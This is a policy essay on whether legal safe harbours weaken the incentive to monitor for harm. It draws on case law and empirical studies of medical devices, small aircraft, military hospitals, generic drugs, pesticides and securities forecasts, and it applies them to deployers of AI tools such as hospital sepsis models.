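The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. Class III devices, such as pacemakers, normally need premarket approval, which requires clinical evidence that the device is safe and effective. Class II devices, such as X-ray machines, usually go through a lighter review called 510(k), in which the maker only has to show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. Most Class I devices need no review before sale. *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) cites a survey of 204 mostly young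 firms that put the average cost of premarket approval at $75 million and of 510(k) clearance at $24 million.

The device statute bars states from imposing safety "requirements" that differ from the federal ones or add to them. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court let a woman's suit against the maker of a failed pacemaker go ahead. The FDA had cleared the pacemaker through 510(k), a review that took about 20 hours on average and checked only that the device was equivalent to earlier ones. The agency had set no specific requirements for the design, so a verdict against the design would not conflict with any.

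*Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) concerned a balloon catheter that burst in a patient's artery. The catheter had premarket approval, a review that took the FDA about 1,200 hours on average, and the maker needed the FDA's permission to change the design or label in ways that affected safety. The Court held that a verdict against the design or label would add to the federal requirements, so the statute barred the suit.

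The protection *Riegel* gives device makers does not expire. If ten years of use show that an approved design fails more often than expected, the maker can generally keep selling it without facing a suit over the design, provided it follows the FDA's rules. Those rules require it to keep reporting deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions. The FDA, rather than injured patients, is mainly responsible for enforcing this duty.

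### Suits that survive approval

*Riegel* still allows what lawyers call parallel claims. A patient can win damages if the maker broke a federal rule and state law independently imposes the same duty. For example, a patient injured by a catheter that departed from the approved design can sue over the manufacturing defect. But the claim can't rest on the breach of federal law alone. In *Buckman v. Plaintiffs' Legal Committee* (2001), the Supreme Court had held that patients cannot sue a company for deceiving the FDA, because punishing that deception is the FDA's job.

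Courts disagree about whether to allow the parallel claim closest to monitoring, which is that a maker failed to report injuries to the FDA. In *Stengel v. Medtronic* (2013), a man paralysed after treatment with a pain pump argued that the company had known of the danger and had not told the agency. The federal appeals court for the western states let his claim proceed, as the court covering Texas had done for a similar one in *Hughes v. Boston Scientific* (2011). Appeals courts in the Midwest and the Southeast have rejected such claims, reasoning that only the FDA can enforce a duty owed to the FDA. State law can also bar them. *Stengel* applied Arizona law, but in *Conklin v. Medtronic* (2018) Arizona's supreme court held that the state recognises no duty to report injuries to the FDA.

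A patient allowed to bring this claim must still prove that a report would have reached their doctor in time to change the treatment. The claim also covers only what the maker failed to pass on. Federal rules require makers to investigate the complaints they receive, but a maker that doesn't try to find out about injuries will receive fewer.

### Where AI medical tools stand

*Riegel* protects few developers of AI medical tools. Well over 90% of the AI-enabled devices on the FDA's public list came through 510(k), so *Lohr* applies and patients can generally sue the developer. A few came through De Novo, a route for new kinds of low- and moderate-risk devices, and its effect on lawsuits is less settled. Only a handful have premarket approval, and the FDA can later drop that requirement, as it did in 2020 when it moved software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms to Class II. Many hospital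 prediction models, including ones hospitals build themselves, have never been through FDA review, so their developers have no approval to rely on.

*Riegel* protects deployers even less. A claim that a hospital ignored warning signs from a diagnostic tool concerns the hospital's conduct, not the design the FDA approved. So if a tool does have premarket approval, an injured patient may be unable to sue the developer but still able to sue the hospital. The RISE Act would create much the same position for many more tools, without requiring FDA approval.

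### How device makers responded

Gentry and McMichael (2020), in *Responses to Liability Immunization*, studied how makers and doctors responded to *Riegel*. After the decision, makers sought approval for more high-risk products. Doctors more exposed to malpractice suits cut their use of the devices that *Riegel* had shielded.

A count of applications doesn't show whether the increase in high-risk products was good or bad for patients. Makers may have brought out valuable devices that they had held back for fear of mistaken verdicts, as Schwartzstein and Shleifer's model predicts, or they may have taken risks that others would now bear.

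The doctors' response matters more for deployers, because it suggests that shielding a maker puts pressure on users who remain liable. But these doctors used the devices less, which helps patients only if the alternative is safer. A hospital in the same position might buy fewer AI tools instead of more closely monitoring the ones it has.

Galasso and Luo (2024), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, followed 45 leading device firms from 1995 to 2020 and matched their products to 37 mass lawsuits comprising more than 215,000 cases. After 2008, the chance that a firm was facing such a suit over a given type of device fell by 3.1 percentage points for devices with premarket approval, relative to high-risk 510(k) devices. *Riegel* reduced suits even though claimants' lawyers had tried to get round it, for instance by alleging manufacturing defects.

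Devices that firms introduced during a lawsuit had fewer reports of death and injury than those introduced before it, and a smaller share of their reports were serious. Devices introduced after the suit ended did even better. Firms also filed more safety-related patents during lawsuits, but the number fell back afterwards.

This is decent evidence that lawsuits push makers towards safer products. But Galasso and Luo had no data on how many patients received each device, and they note that doctors may have avoided using the kinds of device involved in lawsuits in the sickest patients. Their safety results also compare periods before, during and after lawsuits, not approved devices before and after *Riegel*. A mass lawsuit brings bad publicity as well as the risk of damages, so the results don't show how much safety would be lost if the law removed only the risk of damages.

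### Signs that makers fear creating evidence

Other findings by Galasso and Luo support the argument that liability discourages firms from dealing with harm openly. During a lawsuit, the defendant was about 40% less likely to apply to introduce a new device of the same type in a given year. The suits typically lasted about seven years, and applications recovered only after a suit ended, however long it had run. Galasso and Luo suggest that firms waited because a redesign might look like an admission that the old product was defective, and people in the industry told them the same.

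A hospital facing a suit over its sepsis model might hesitate to retrain the model for the same reason. The risk would usually be smaller than the hospital thinks, because federal courts and most states do not let a claimant use a later repair to prove earlier negligence. But lawyers can sometimes introduce the repair for another purpose, and a cautious legal department may not want to risk that.

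Galasso and Luo also found that reports of harm create legal risk mainly when the public can see them. The FDA normally publishes reports of injuries and malfunctions, but between 1999 and 2019 it let some makers file reports in bulk and kept 5.8 million of these out of its public database. In Galasso and Luo's data, each extra thousand public reports about a firm's devices of a given type was associated with a 0.4-percentage-point rise in the chance of litigation, while extra hidden reports made no difference.

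Lawyers search the public database for possible cases, even though federal law generally stops them from using a maker's mandatory reports as evidence. A rule that only kept a deployer's test results out of court might therefore do little to reduce its fear of lawsuits if the results were still published. However, Galasso and Luo found no sign that makers used the hidden reporting system to conceal their worst incidents. Firms with more deaths and injuries filed fewer hidden reports, partly because the FDA did not allow such reports for deaths and some serious injuries.

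### When devices lost their compliance defence

Rogers studies whole types of device that the FDA moved into a lower class, and compares their injury reports with those for similar devices that stayed in their class. The move changed how much review a new device needed before sale, but it did not always change the maker's exposure to suits.

| Change | Review before sale | Makers' exposure to suits | Serious injuries |
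|---|---|---|---|
| Class III to Class II | Lighter | Little change, according to Rogers | No significant change, though hospitalisations may have risen |
| Class II to Class I, 1990s | Mostly removed | Rose, because makers lost a compliance defence | Hospitalisations fell by 61–71% |
| Class II to Class I, 2015 | Mostly removed | No change, because there was no defence left to lose | No detectable change |

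If Rogers is right, the makers of these Class II devices had been in the same position as the firm in Shavell's example, where immunity for meeting a standard meant only as a minimum leads to bad results. In the 1990s, 510(k) clearance often helped makers in court, though a committee of the Institute of Medicine judged in 2011 that clearance was not enough to assure safety. When a device moved to Class I, its makers no longer had to go through the review and lost the legal protection that came with it, and injuries fell.

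The differences between firms fit this explanation. Large firms, which have more to lose in court, became over 150% more likely to file a safety-related patent. Small firms responded less, and injuries from their devices fell less. A small firm can avoid paying a large award by going bankrupt, and the share of claims against small firms that ended in bankruptcy rose sharply after the devices lost their protection.

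Even so, a fall of 61–71% is surprisingly large. *Lohr* had already narrowed the defence in 1996, before many of the devices Rogers studies moved to Class I. Some lower courts continued to protect 510(k) devices, but their makers can hardly have gone from full immunity to none. The death counts are also very small, at about 0.2 a year per device type before the change.

The injury figures also depend on what makers report, and a maker that has just become easier to sue may report fewer injuries, which would make its devices look safer. Rogers doubts that makers did this, citing strict enforcement of the reporting rules and the lack of any change in 2015. The 2015 result is only a partial answer, because liability didn't change that year, so makers had no new reason to hold reports back. A firm that only wanted to hide injuries would have no need for new safety inventions, so the increase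 in safety patents is better evidence of a real improvement.

Rogers's results apply best to old, well-understood products. Removing review was less safe for newer types of device. For devices moved from Class III to II, the estimated change in the share of reports that were serious reached zero at about 30 years on the market. For those moved from Class II to I, it reached zero at about 63 years. Devices older than this became safer after the change. Most AI medical tools are much younger, and their suppliers keep changing them, so these results give weak support for replacing review of AI tools with lawsuits, but stronger support for not granting immunity in return for a light review.

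### Pilots who could no longer sue

Device makers are roughly in the position of AI developers. Deployers are more like the doctors who choose a device or the pilots who fly an aircraft somebody else built.

In 1994 Congress barred most suits against the makers of small aircraft once an aircraft was more than 18 years old. Before that, Cessna, Beech and Piper could be sued over any plane they had built, going back to around 1930. By 2001 typical makers faced about 80 suits a year, down from a peak of 900 in the early 1980s.

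Under the U.S. *General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994*, a maker loses this protection if it knowingly misled the Federal Aviation Administration or withheld required information about the aircraft's performance, maintenance or operation. AVweb's *GARA* lists other exceptions, including claims by people who were not on board, and notes that a new component starts its own 18-year period.

Helland and Tabarrok (2008), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, used the age limit to isolate how pilots and owners responded. A maker designs an aircraft long before it turns 18, so a sudden change at that age is unlikely to come from the design. Helland and Tabarrok sampled 20,000 aircraft from official records for 1982 to 2003 and controlled for each aircraft's model, age and year of manufacture.

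The yearly chance of an accident fell by about 11% among aircraft whose makers could no longer be sued, a drop of a little under one in a thousand from about 7.4 in a thousand. Helland and Tabarrok found almost the same effect when they compared aircraft before and after they turned 18, using only the years after 1994. The effect disappeared, as it should have, when they pretended that Congress had passed the law in 1987. A narrower comparison of 17- and 19-year-old aircraft showed a fall of about 15%, but this was not statistically significant. Marginal Revolution's *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013), Tabarrok's blog summary of the published study, gives the final estimate as 13.6%.

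Pilots seem to have become more careful because they or their families could no longer recover losses from the maker. The share of aircraft in active use fell by about 5%, and night flying, which is more dangerous, fell by about two-thirds from a low base. Pilots who crashed were more likely to have filed a flight plan and worn seat belts.

Pilots became more careful when the law protected aircraft makers from suits, which left pilots to bear more of the losses from a crash. A safe harbour for AI deployers would reduce the deployers' own share of the losses from harm, so it should not be expected to make them more careful. Even if the law protected only developers, a hospital would have a weaker reason for care than a pilot, because the pilot is on board and could be hurt.

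The study also provides little evidence on what makers did. Helland and Tabarrok treat a maker's safety effort as fixed once it has built the aircraft, but a maker can still learn that an old part is cracking and warn owners. If makers became slower to give such warnings after 1994, pilots more than made up for it, since accidents still fell. Helland and Tabarrok caution that aviation is heavily regulated and that pilots have unusually good safety information. A job applicant has no comparable way to protect herself against an employer's faulty screening model.

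Liability had also affected which aircraft people flew. Nelson and Drews (2008), in *Strict Product Liability and Safety*, report that makers' liability costs rose by 775% between 1976 and 1986. They attribute a 90% fall in sales of new aircraft to this increase, and estimate that the ageing of the fleet raised the accident rate by 25–35% between 1981 and 2000. They probably blame liability too much for the fall in sales, since fuel prices and a recession also hurt small aviation in those years. But liability could plausibly have caused accidents by keeping older aircraft in use, and it could harm patients in the same way if a hospital kept an outdated tool because the supplier of a better one was afraid to sell it.

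### Soldiers who could not sue their doctors

Military hospitals are a closer comparison for AI deployers than pilots are, because a hospital's mistakes, like a deployer's, mostly hurt other people. The evidence from these hospitals counts against the view that liability improves safety.

Soldiers on active duty cannot sue over negligent treatment at a military hospital, but their spouses and children can. Soldiers can sue if the negligent treatment was at a civilian hospital. Researchers seldom find a setting where some patients can sue and similar ones can't, according to NBER's *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018).

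Soldiers are younger and fitter than many other patients, so comparing them directly with their families would be misleading. Frakes and Gruber (2019), in *Defensive Medicine*, therefore also studied what happened when hospitals on military bases closed. Soldiers and their families both had to go elsewhere, but only the soldiers gained the right to sue over their care. If soldiers' care changed more than their families', the right to sue was a likely reason.

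Frakes and Gruber found what they call suggestive evidence that immunity reduced spending on inpatient care by 5%, with no measurable harm to patients. Doctors who could be sued seem to have provided extra care that did their patients little good, perhaps to protect themselves. If monitoring of AI worked the same way, a safe harbour would mainly cut tests that hospitals ran to protect themselves from lawsuits.

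Immunity sometimes led to more treatment. In a later study of childbirth by the same two economists, doctors who could not be sued performed about 4% more caesareans, according to MD+DI's *What If We Couldn't Sue Our Doctors for Malpractice?*. Gruber's explanation is that doctors who can be sued may operate less often because they fear being blamed for an unnecessary or botched operation. The effect of liability therefore depends on which mistake the doctor expects to be sued for. The same is probably true of a hospital deciding how much to test its AI tools.

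The spending result may not apply directly to AI deployers. Military patients who can sue must sue the federal government, so their doctors don't pay damages themselves. The study therefore compares care where suits are barred with care where the government pays the damages. A private hospital that pays its own damages might respond more strongly to a bar on suits. Military hospitals also had other checks on their doctors, such as professional discipline and review by colleagues. These checks work best when a colleague can see that something has gone wrong with a particular patient, and are less likely to detect a gradual decline in a sepsis model's performance.

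"No measurable harm" also does not rule out harm too small or too rare to show in the data. The study measures the care doctors gave individual patients, whereas monitoring an AI system is the organisation's job. Skipping an unnecessary scan affects one patient, but a hospital that skips a useful drift test leaves every later patient exposed to the same error.

Protecting users may also affect what makers produce. Galasso and Luo report that their earlier work found firms patented fewer medical devices after states reduced doctors' exposure to malpractice suits. One likely reason is that doctors who worry less about being sued are less interested in paying for technology that reduces risk. By the same logic, a hospital with a safe harbour might monitor its AI tools less and also stop asking developers for better monitoring software. This is a guess, since medical device patents are only loosely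 comparable to features in a hospital's software contract.

### How close these studies come to measuring monitoring

None of these studies directly observes how hard anyone looked for harm. Gentry and McMichael count applications and device use, while Frakes and Gruber measure spending and patients' health. Galasso and Luo, like Rogers, rely mainly on injury reports and patents. A product may become safer through closer monitoring or through better design before sale, which AI deployers seldom control.

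Injury reports are an especially poor measure of how makers respond to protection from lawsuits. A protected maker that stopped following up complaints would have fewer injuries to report, so its devices could appear to have become safer. The same problem would affect a study that compared the number of AI errors hospitals reported before and after a safe harbour took effect.

Helland and Tabarrok's crash data come closest to counting monitoring, because they record whether anyone had inspected the aircraft in the past year. After the makers gained protection, inspections became 5.5% more common among the older aircraft that crashed. The sample is unrepresentative, because owners who inspect their aircraft should crash less and so appear in it less often. Helland and Tabarrok therefore looked separately at crashes that investigators blamed on the weather alone, where a missed inspection should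 not have mattered. The increase among those crashes was 14.5%.

Even this measure is rough. Federal rules already required this routine inspection, and the data do not show how thorough it was or whether the owner fixed any problems found. Helland and Tabarrok also had too few crashes of each kind to allow for differences between aircraft models in this part of the study. Still, the measure shows whether someone inspected the aircraft, so it is better evidence about checking than a count of injuries.

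## Who updates the warnings when a maker cannot be sued? Prescription drugs

Finding a danger in a prescription drug helps patients only if someone acts on it, usually by strengthening the label, which tells doctors and patients how to use the drug and what harm it can do. Under American law, the company that sells a drug under its brand name can add a warning on its own, but a company that sells a generic copy must use the brand's warnings. Since 2011, patients have mostly been unable to sue generic makers over what those warnings leave out.

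The two rules reflect a disagreement about whether a regulator can take over a firm's duty to act on new knowledge. Those who favour the regulator argue that someone has to limit drug warnings, because too many can obscure the important ones or scare patients away from a useful drug. Shavell's argument for leaving the duty with firms is that they often know more than the regulator about their own risks. The FDA has taken both sides. In 1998 it described its labelling rules as minimum standards that states could add to, but in 2006 it declared that suits over warnings threatened its role as the expert agency.

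### Brand-name makers

In 2000 Diana Levine, a professional musician, went to a clinic with a migraine, and a physician assistant injected Phenergan, an anti-nausea drug, straight into her vein. The drug causes gangrene if it enters an artery. Some of it did, and doctors had to amputate her forearm. Giving the drug through a drip would have almost eliminated the risk. The label warned about the drug entering an artery but did not specifically warn against injecting it straight into a vein, and a jury awarded Levine $7.4 million against the maker, Wyeth.

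In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected Wyeth's argument that federal law blocked the suit because the FDA had approved the label. An FDA regulation lets a brand-name maker strengthen a warning as soon as it files the change, without waiting for approval. The FDA can reverse the change later, but Wyeth had no clear evidence that the agency would have. The Court held that a maker is responsible for its label as long as the drug is on the market. It noted that the FDA had limited resources to monitor 11,000 drugs and that lawsuits uncover unknown hazards.

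Wyeth also argued that a maker could use this route only if it had new information. The Court replied that a new analysis of old data counts. Levine had presented evidence of at least 20 earlier amputations, which Wyeth could have analysed together. A maker that never looked for a pattern in its injury reports therefore can't excuse an outdated label by saying it had already sent each report to the FDA.

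Ten years later the Court explained what "clear evidence" meant. More than 500 patients had sued Merck over Fosamax, an osteoporosis drug that can lead to an unusual kind of thigh fracture. In 2008 Merck had asked the FDA for permission to warn of "stress fractures". The FDA rejected the wording, because stress fractures might not be the same injury, and invited Merck to submit a revised request. Merck withdrew the request, then argued in court that the FDA would have refused any warning.

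Under the U.S. Supreme Court's *Merck Sharp & Dohme Corp. v. Albrecht et al* (2019), a brand-name maker has this defence only if it fully informed the FDA of the reasons for the warning and the FDA replied that it would not approve that warning. A maker can no longer rely on a guess about what the FDA would have done. The Court also helped Merck by having judges instead of juries decide whether the defence applies. But makers now have a reason to disclose their evidence, because a maker that withholds it from the FDA cannot use the defence.

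### Generic makers

A 1984 law lets generic makers skip the expensive clinical trials if they show their drug is equivalent to one already approved. In return, the generic's safety labelling must match the brand's. The law made generics common. They rose from 19% of drugs sold in 1984 to 75% of prescriptions dispensed in 2009, and now account for about 90%.

Gladys Mensing and Julie Demahy took generic metoclopramide, a digestive drug, for several years and developed tardive dyskinesia, a severe and often irreversible movement disorder. They argued that the makers should have given a stronger warning about long-term use. The FDA told the Court that a generic maker could not use the quick route open to brand-name makers or write to doctors with a new warning. It said a generic maker had to bring its concerns to the FDA, which could then work with the brand-name company on a new label for all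 makers of the drug.

In *PLIVA, Inc. v. Mensing* (2011), the U.S. Supreme Court held, five to four, that federal law blocked the patients' suits. State law required a safer label and federal law required the same label as the brand's, so the makers could not obey both. The patients replied that the makers had never asked the FDA for a change. The majority called this a fair argument but rejected it, because the test was whether a maker could independently do what state law required, and asking the FDA would not by itself have produced a safer label. The majority conceded that the result made little sense from the patients' point of view, since they could have sued if their pharmacists had given them the brand-name drug.

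Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting, would have blocked a suit only if the maker showed that the FDA would not have approved a stronger label. Under her test, a generic maker that found a danger would have had a reason to report it and ask for a new warning. Under the majority's test, a maker that never asks is as protected from suits as one that asks and is refused.

The Court extended this protection two years later in *Mutual Pharmaceutical v. Bartlett* (2013). Karen Bartlett had suffered a severe skin reaction to sulindac, a generic painkiller, and a jury awarded her $21 million because it found the drug unreasonably dangerous. According to SCOTUSblog's *Details*, the lower court thought the maker could have obeyed both state and federal law by not selling sulindac in New Hampshire, where Bartlett sued. The Supreme Court disagreed, again by five votes to four, ruling that a company "is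 not required to cease acting altogether in order to avoid liability" (quoted in Faegre Drinker 2013).

Federal law still requires generic makers to monitor for harm. They must have written procedures for collecting injury reports and must review reports from any source. They must also investigate serious and unexpected reactions promptly and tell the FDA about them within 15 days. Patients can no longer enforce these duties indirectly by suing over the warnings, which leaves enforcement to the FDA.

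### How late the warnings came

New dangers often emerge long after a drug is approved. *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing et al., 2017) followed 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. About a third later had a safety event, meaning a withdrawal, a new boxed warning (the FDA's strongest kind) or a safety alert. The median time from approval to a drug's first event was 4.2 years, much shorter than for the drugs in the court cases.

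| Drug | FDA approval | Early sign of the danger | Stronger warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phenergan injection | 1955 | Wyeth learned of an amputation in 1967 | Boxed warning in 2009 |
| Metoclopramide | 1980 | The label mentioned the movement disorder from 1985 | Twelve-week limit in 2004, boxed warning in 2009 |
| Fosamax | 1995 | Merck's scientists raised a theoretical concern in 1990–91 | Warning about thigh fractures in 2011 |

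These cases ended in major litigation, so they are probably worse than average. They don't show that liability works well. Wyeth and Merck could both be sued throughout, yet Wyeth had decades of amputation reports and did not add a specific warning. Merck received reports from doctors, including one whose colleagues had started calling the injury the "Fosamax fracture", and its own statistical analysis showed a significant number of thigh fractures. Merck added the warning only when the FDA ordered it, and at first resisted the FDA's wording.

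The FDA's record on Phenergan was no better. It suggested new wording about arteries in 1987, and Wyeth sent back a revised label in 1988. The FDA didn't respond until 1996, when it told Wyeth to keep the existing wording. The trial court found that neither the FDA nor Wyeth had given more than passing attention to the risk of direct injection. The FDA required a boxed warning in September 2009, six months after the Supreme Court's ruling. The timing suggests, but does not prove, that publicity from Levine's suit helped bring about the change.

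### Generics with no brand left

When a brand is still on sale, its maker can still be sued and so still has a financial reason to look for new risks. Generic copies then get the benefit of its monitoring. But brand-name companies often stop selling a drug once cheap copies arrive. Studies that the U.S. Supreme Court dissenters cited in *Mensing* put the share of generic drugs with no brand still on sale at between a third and a half, and a 2012 industry study put it at 45%. For these drugs, no current maker may face a suit over the warnings. (These are shares of drugs, not of prescriptions, and some of the drugs are rarely used.)

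A few states partly fill the gap by letting patients who took a generic sue the brand-name company that wrote the label. California's supreme court allowed this in *T.H. v. Novartis* (2017), even though Novartis had sold the brand years before the injury. Most states don't allow such claims. In states that do, the brand-name company has a reason to get the label right before it sells the brand, but it can't change the label afterwards.

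The FDA told the Court in *Mensing* that genuinely new information about drugs in long use was infrequent. If so, little is lost when nobody has a strong reason to look for it, but a low rate of discovery can also mean that few firms are looking. Public Citizen, a consumer group that wanted generic makers to have more responsibility, counted more than 50 drugs that, between 2008 and early 2013, gained a boxed warning after generics were on sale. That is a small fraction of all drugs, but boxed warnings concern death and serious injury.

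The obvious test is to compare generic makers' injury reports and requests for new warnings before and after June 2011, but nobody appears to have published such a study. It would be hard to do well because doctors often report a reaction under the brand's name when the patient took a generic, so the reports do not reliably show which maker's drug was involved.

Evidence from before 2011, when many courts let patients sue generic makers, suggests that any fall in requests for stronger labels would have been small. The makers in *Mensing* told the Court there was no evidence that a generic company had ever made such a request under the duty the FDA described. They had an interest in denying that duty, but the FDA also conceded that it had no formal regulation setting out the process. Requests can't fall much if they were already close to zero, although makers may have cut back on other monitoring,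 such as following up injury reports.

Some generic makers did not even copy the brand's new warnings. When the label for Reglan, the brand-name version of metoclopramide, gained its twelve-week limit in 2004, PLIVA did not add the limit to its own label. In *Fulgenzi v. PLIVA* (2013), a federal appeals court allowed a patient to sue over the omission, because federal law also required the update and so did not conflict with her state-law claim. Other courts have rejected similar claims. Where such claims succeed, a generic maker has a reason to check the brand's label regularly, but not to look for dangers that the brand's maker has missed.

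### The FDA's failed attempt to change the rule

In November 2013 the FDA proposed to let generic makers strengthen a warning without waiting for approval, as brand-name makers could. The generic's label would have differed from the brand's until the FDA decided whether every version's label should change. The generic maker would have had to send its evidence to the brand-name company, and the FDA would have posted the pending change online. *Mensing* protected generic makers from suits because they could not change their labels, so the rule would also have exposed them again.

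Generic makers objected that several versions of the same drug could carry different warnings at once, which would confuse doctors and pharmacists. They also pointed out that a company that had never run the clinical trials might lack the data to judge a new risk, and that fear of lawsuits could lead it to add warnings the evidence did not support. Their trade association published an estimate that the rule would cost $4 billion a year, nearly all of it from lawsuits. The FDA's estimate was less than $30,000 a year, but it counted the paperwork and not the lawsuits.

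The objection about conflicting labels is serious, but brand-name and generic drug companies jointly proposed a way round it. Makers would send new safety information to the FDA, which would decide quickly and order every version of a drug to change its label at the same time. This would have kept the labels the same, but it would also have left generic makers protected from suits and made timely warnings depend on how quickly the FDA acted. The Phenergan correspondence gives little reason to expect the FDA to act quickly.

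The FDA withdrew its proposal in December 2018, citing the burden on generic makers and the risk of higher prices. In 2020 Congress gave the FDA power to update the labels of some older generics whose brand-name versions had left the market. That helps with labels already known to be out of date, but the FDA still depends on somebody noticing a danger and reporting it.

### Michigan's shield for approved drugs

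Michigan protected drug makers more than any other state did. Under a law passed in 1995 and effective in 1996, a maker was not liable for an injury from a drug if the FDA had approved the drug and its label. The law covered both brand-name and generic drugs. It did not apply if the maker had bribed an official, or had withheld or misrepresented information that would have led the FDA to refuse or withdraw approval.

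The exception for withheld information might have given makers a reason to be open with the FDA, but a federal appeals court made it very hard to use. In *Garcia v. Wyeth-Ayerst* (2004), the court held that patients could rely on the exception only if the FDA itself had found that the maker deceived it, which is unlikely if the deception worked. Michigan repealed the shield in late 2023, effective February 2024.

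No study appears to have measured whether the shield made drug makers less watchful, and one would probably have found little effect. Makers use one label for the whole country, and Michigan has about 3% of the population. A company that stopped investigating injuries because Michigan patients couldn't sue could still have been sued everywhere else. The shield therefore affected who received compensation much more than monitoring. A state safe harbour for AI deployers could change behaviour more, because most landlords and many hospitals operate in only one state, so it would protect them from most suits.

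### Pesticide labels in 2026

The Supreme Court ruled on warnings again in *Monsanto v. Durnell* on 25 June 2026. John Durnell, from Missouri, blamed his cancer on Roundup, a weedkiller containing glyphosate, and won at trial because the label did not warn of cancer. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court backs Monsanto in its fight against liability from popular weed killer* (2026) reports that thousands of people had brought similar suits.

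The federal pesticide statute bars states from imposing labelling requirements "in addition to or different from" the federal ones. The Court held, by seven votes to two, that a label approved by the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets the federal requirement. The Regulatory Review's *EPA-Approved Pesticide Labels Reign Supreme* (2026) explains that a state court therefore cannot hold a maker that used the approved label liable for failing to warn. According to the law firm Bergeson & Campbell, the dissenters regarded the EPA's approval only as initial evidence that a label was adequate, so a patient could still have shown that it was not.

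FindLaw reports that the Missouri court had noted that Monsanto could have asked the EPA for a different label. The Supreme Court's decision makes that irrelevant to liability, much as *Mensing* did for generic drugs. Justices Sotomayor and Elena Kagan, who had dissented in *Mensing*, were in the majority this time (Hjelmaas, *SCOTUS Rules FIFRA Preempts State Failure-to-Warn Claims for Roundup Cancer Warnings*). Their votes in the two cases are easier to reconcile because the pesticide statute has an express preemption clause and the statute on prescription drugs does not.

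Glyphosate is also a better case for trusting the regulator than Phenergan was. The EPA had repeatedly examined whether glyphosate causes cancer and concluded that it probably does not, although the World Health Organization's cancer agency disagreed in 2015. But the protection comes from approval of the label, so it also covers dangers the EPA has examined less closely. Makers must still send the EPA new evidence of harm, and the EPA reviews each pesticide at least every 15 years.

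The law firm Dechert notes that the Court relied on *Riegel*, the medical device case, and signalled that its reasoning extends to similar statutes on over-the-counter drugs, cosmetics and some foods. The effect on people injured by over-the-counter drugs or cosmetics should be limited, because Congress expressly preserved product liability suits when it preempted state rules on those products, as the U.S. Supreme Court noted in *Wyeth*. *Wyeth* still governs brand-name prescription drugs. If Congress copied the pesticide statute's wording into an AI preemption bill, an agency's approval of a tool's warnings or instructions could be enough to block damages suits.

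### Deployers who cannot change the model

A hospital that buys a sepsis model is in some ways like a generic drug manufacturer. It can't rewrite the model or the developer's instructions, and it may have to ask the developer to fix a fault. The developer may also stop supporting the model while hospitals are still using it, just as a brand-name manufacturer can leave the market. A hospital might therefore argue that it should not be liable for a fault it had no power to correct.

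But generic makers won protection because federal law prohibited the one step that state law required, and a hospital seldom faces such a conflict. It can compare the model's predictions with later diagnoses, warn its own nurses, report the fault to the developer, restrict the model to patients for whom it works, or switch it off. In *Bartlett*, the Court held that a firm didn't have to stop selling a drug to avoid a conflict between state and federal law. That reasoning doesn't apply where no federal law requires the hospital to use the model in a particular way, because state and federal law then don't conflict.

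Stopping is also usually less drastic for a deployer. A generic maker that withdraws a drug loses its sales and may leave patients without an affordable medicine. An employer that switches off a faulty hiring tool can go back to reading applications. Some hospitals would lose more by stopping, since a model with a known fault may still catch more cases than busy staff would without it. Even then, the hospital needs to know how large the fault is before it can decide whether to keep using the model.

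Drug makers also receive some information without looking for it, because doctors and patients send them injury reports and outside researchers publish studies of drugs that millions of people take. A landlord's screening model may assess only a few hundred applicants a year, and most of those rejected never learn why. If the landlord stops checking for harm, there may be no outside reports for anyone else to act on.

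## Do courts insist that safeguards stay current? The securities safe harbour

Legislators can make legal protection conditional on deployers continuing to check their systems, as Colorado's 2024 act did and Utah's chatbot law does. This condition gives deployers a reason to stay alert for years if courts refuse protection to those whose safeguards are out of date, but not if a well-written document is enough to satisfy a judge.

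Courts have had little chance to apply the AI statutes, but for three decades they have applied a similar condition to American companies that publish forecasts. Defence lawyers tell these companies that they must keep their warnings to investors up to date. Critics of corporate disclosure complain that long, vague warnings still protect companies from liability, and there is evidence for both views.

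### What the 1995 act protects

A company that publishes a forecast and misses it may face a suit from investors who bought its shares at too high a price. Nelson and Pritchard (2014), in *Carrot or Stick?*, explain that Congress thought fear of such suits was discouraging managers from telling investors what they expected. The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 therefore created a safe harbour for "forward-looking statements", such as a prediction of next year's sales. The safe harbour does not cover statements about the past or present and applies only to private suits, so the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator, can still act.

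Cydney Posner, a lawyer at the firm Cooley, quotes the two main ways to qualify. Under the warning route, the act protects a forecast that comes with "meaningful cautionary statements identifying important factors" that could make the results differ. Under the knowledge route, it protects a forecast if the investor cannot prove that the speaker actually knew it was false or misleading. (The act also protects forecasts too trivial to matter to investors.)

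The two routes can encourage opposite behaviour. Suppose a software company forecasts 10% growth while its largest customer is thinking of leaving. To use the warning route, the company should tell investors that it might lose a major customer, so somebody has to ask the sales staff every quarter which customers are unhappy. Under the knowledge route, the chief executive is better off not knowing about the customer, because recklessness is not enough to make a company liable for a false forecast, although it is enough for a false statement about the present.

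A company needs only one of the routes. If its executives honestly don't know about a problem, the knowledge route protects them however old their warnings are. Warnings matter most when executives may have known about the problem. The law firm Paul Weiss (2010) explains that, under a leading appeal decision, good enough warnings protect a forecast even if investors allege that executives knew it was false.

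Even an honest company has a reason to write good warnings, because they can end a suit early. A judge who finds the warnings adequate can dismiss the case without asking what anyone knew, before the company has to hand over internal documents.

### Warnings that stayed the same

In November 2001 the medical products maker Baxter forecast that its revenue would grow by a percentage in the "low teens" the following year. It repeated the forecast until July 2002, when it published disappointing results and its shares fell from $43 to $32. Investors sued, alleging that Baxter had known about several problems, including the closure of two plants that made its cheapest dialysis products and a sterility failure that cost more than $10 million.

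Baxter's warnings mentioned interest rates, competition, manufacturing capacity and much else. The trial court found them good enough and dismissed the suit. The federal appeals court in Chicago reversed the dismissal in *Asher v. Baxter International Incorporated* (2004). Judge Frank Easterbrook, who wrote the opinion, accepted that the warnings were specific to Baxter and that a company need not predict what will go wrong. But he held that it must name the main risks it faces when it makes the forecast, and Baxter's warnings "remained fixed even as the risks changed". Baxter had closed plants and destroyed contaminated products without changing the warnings.

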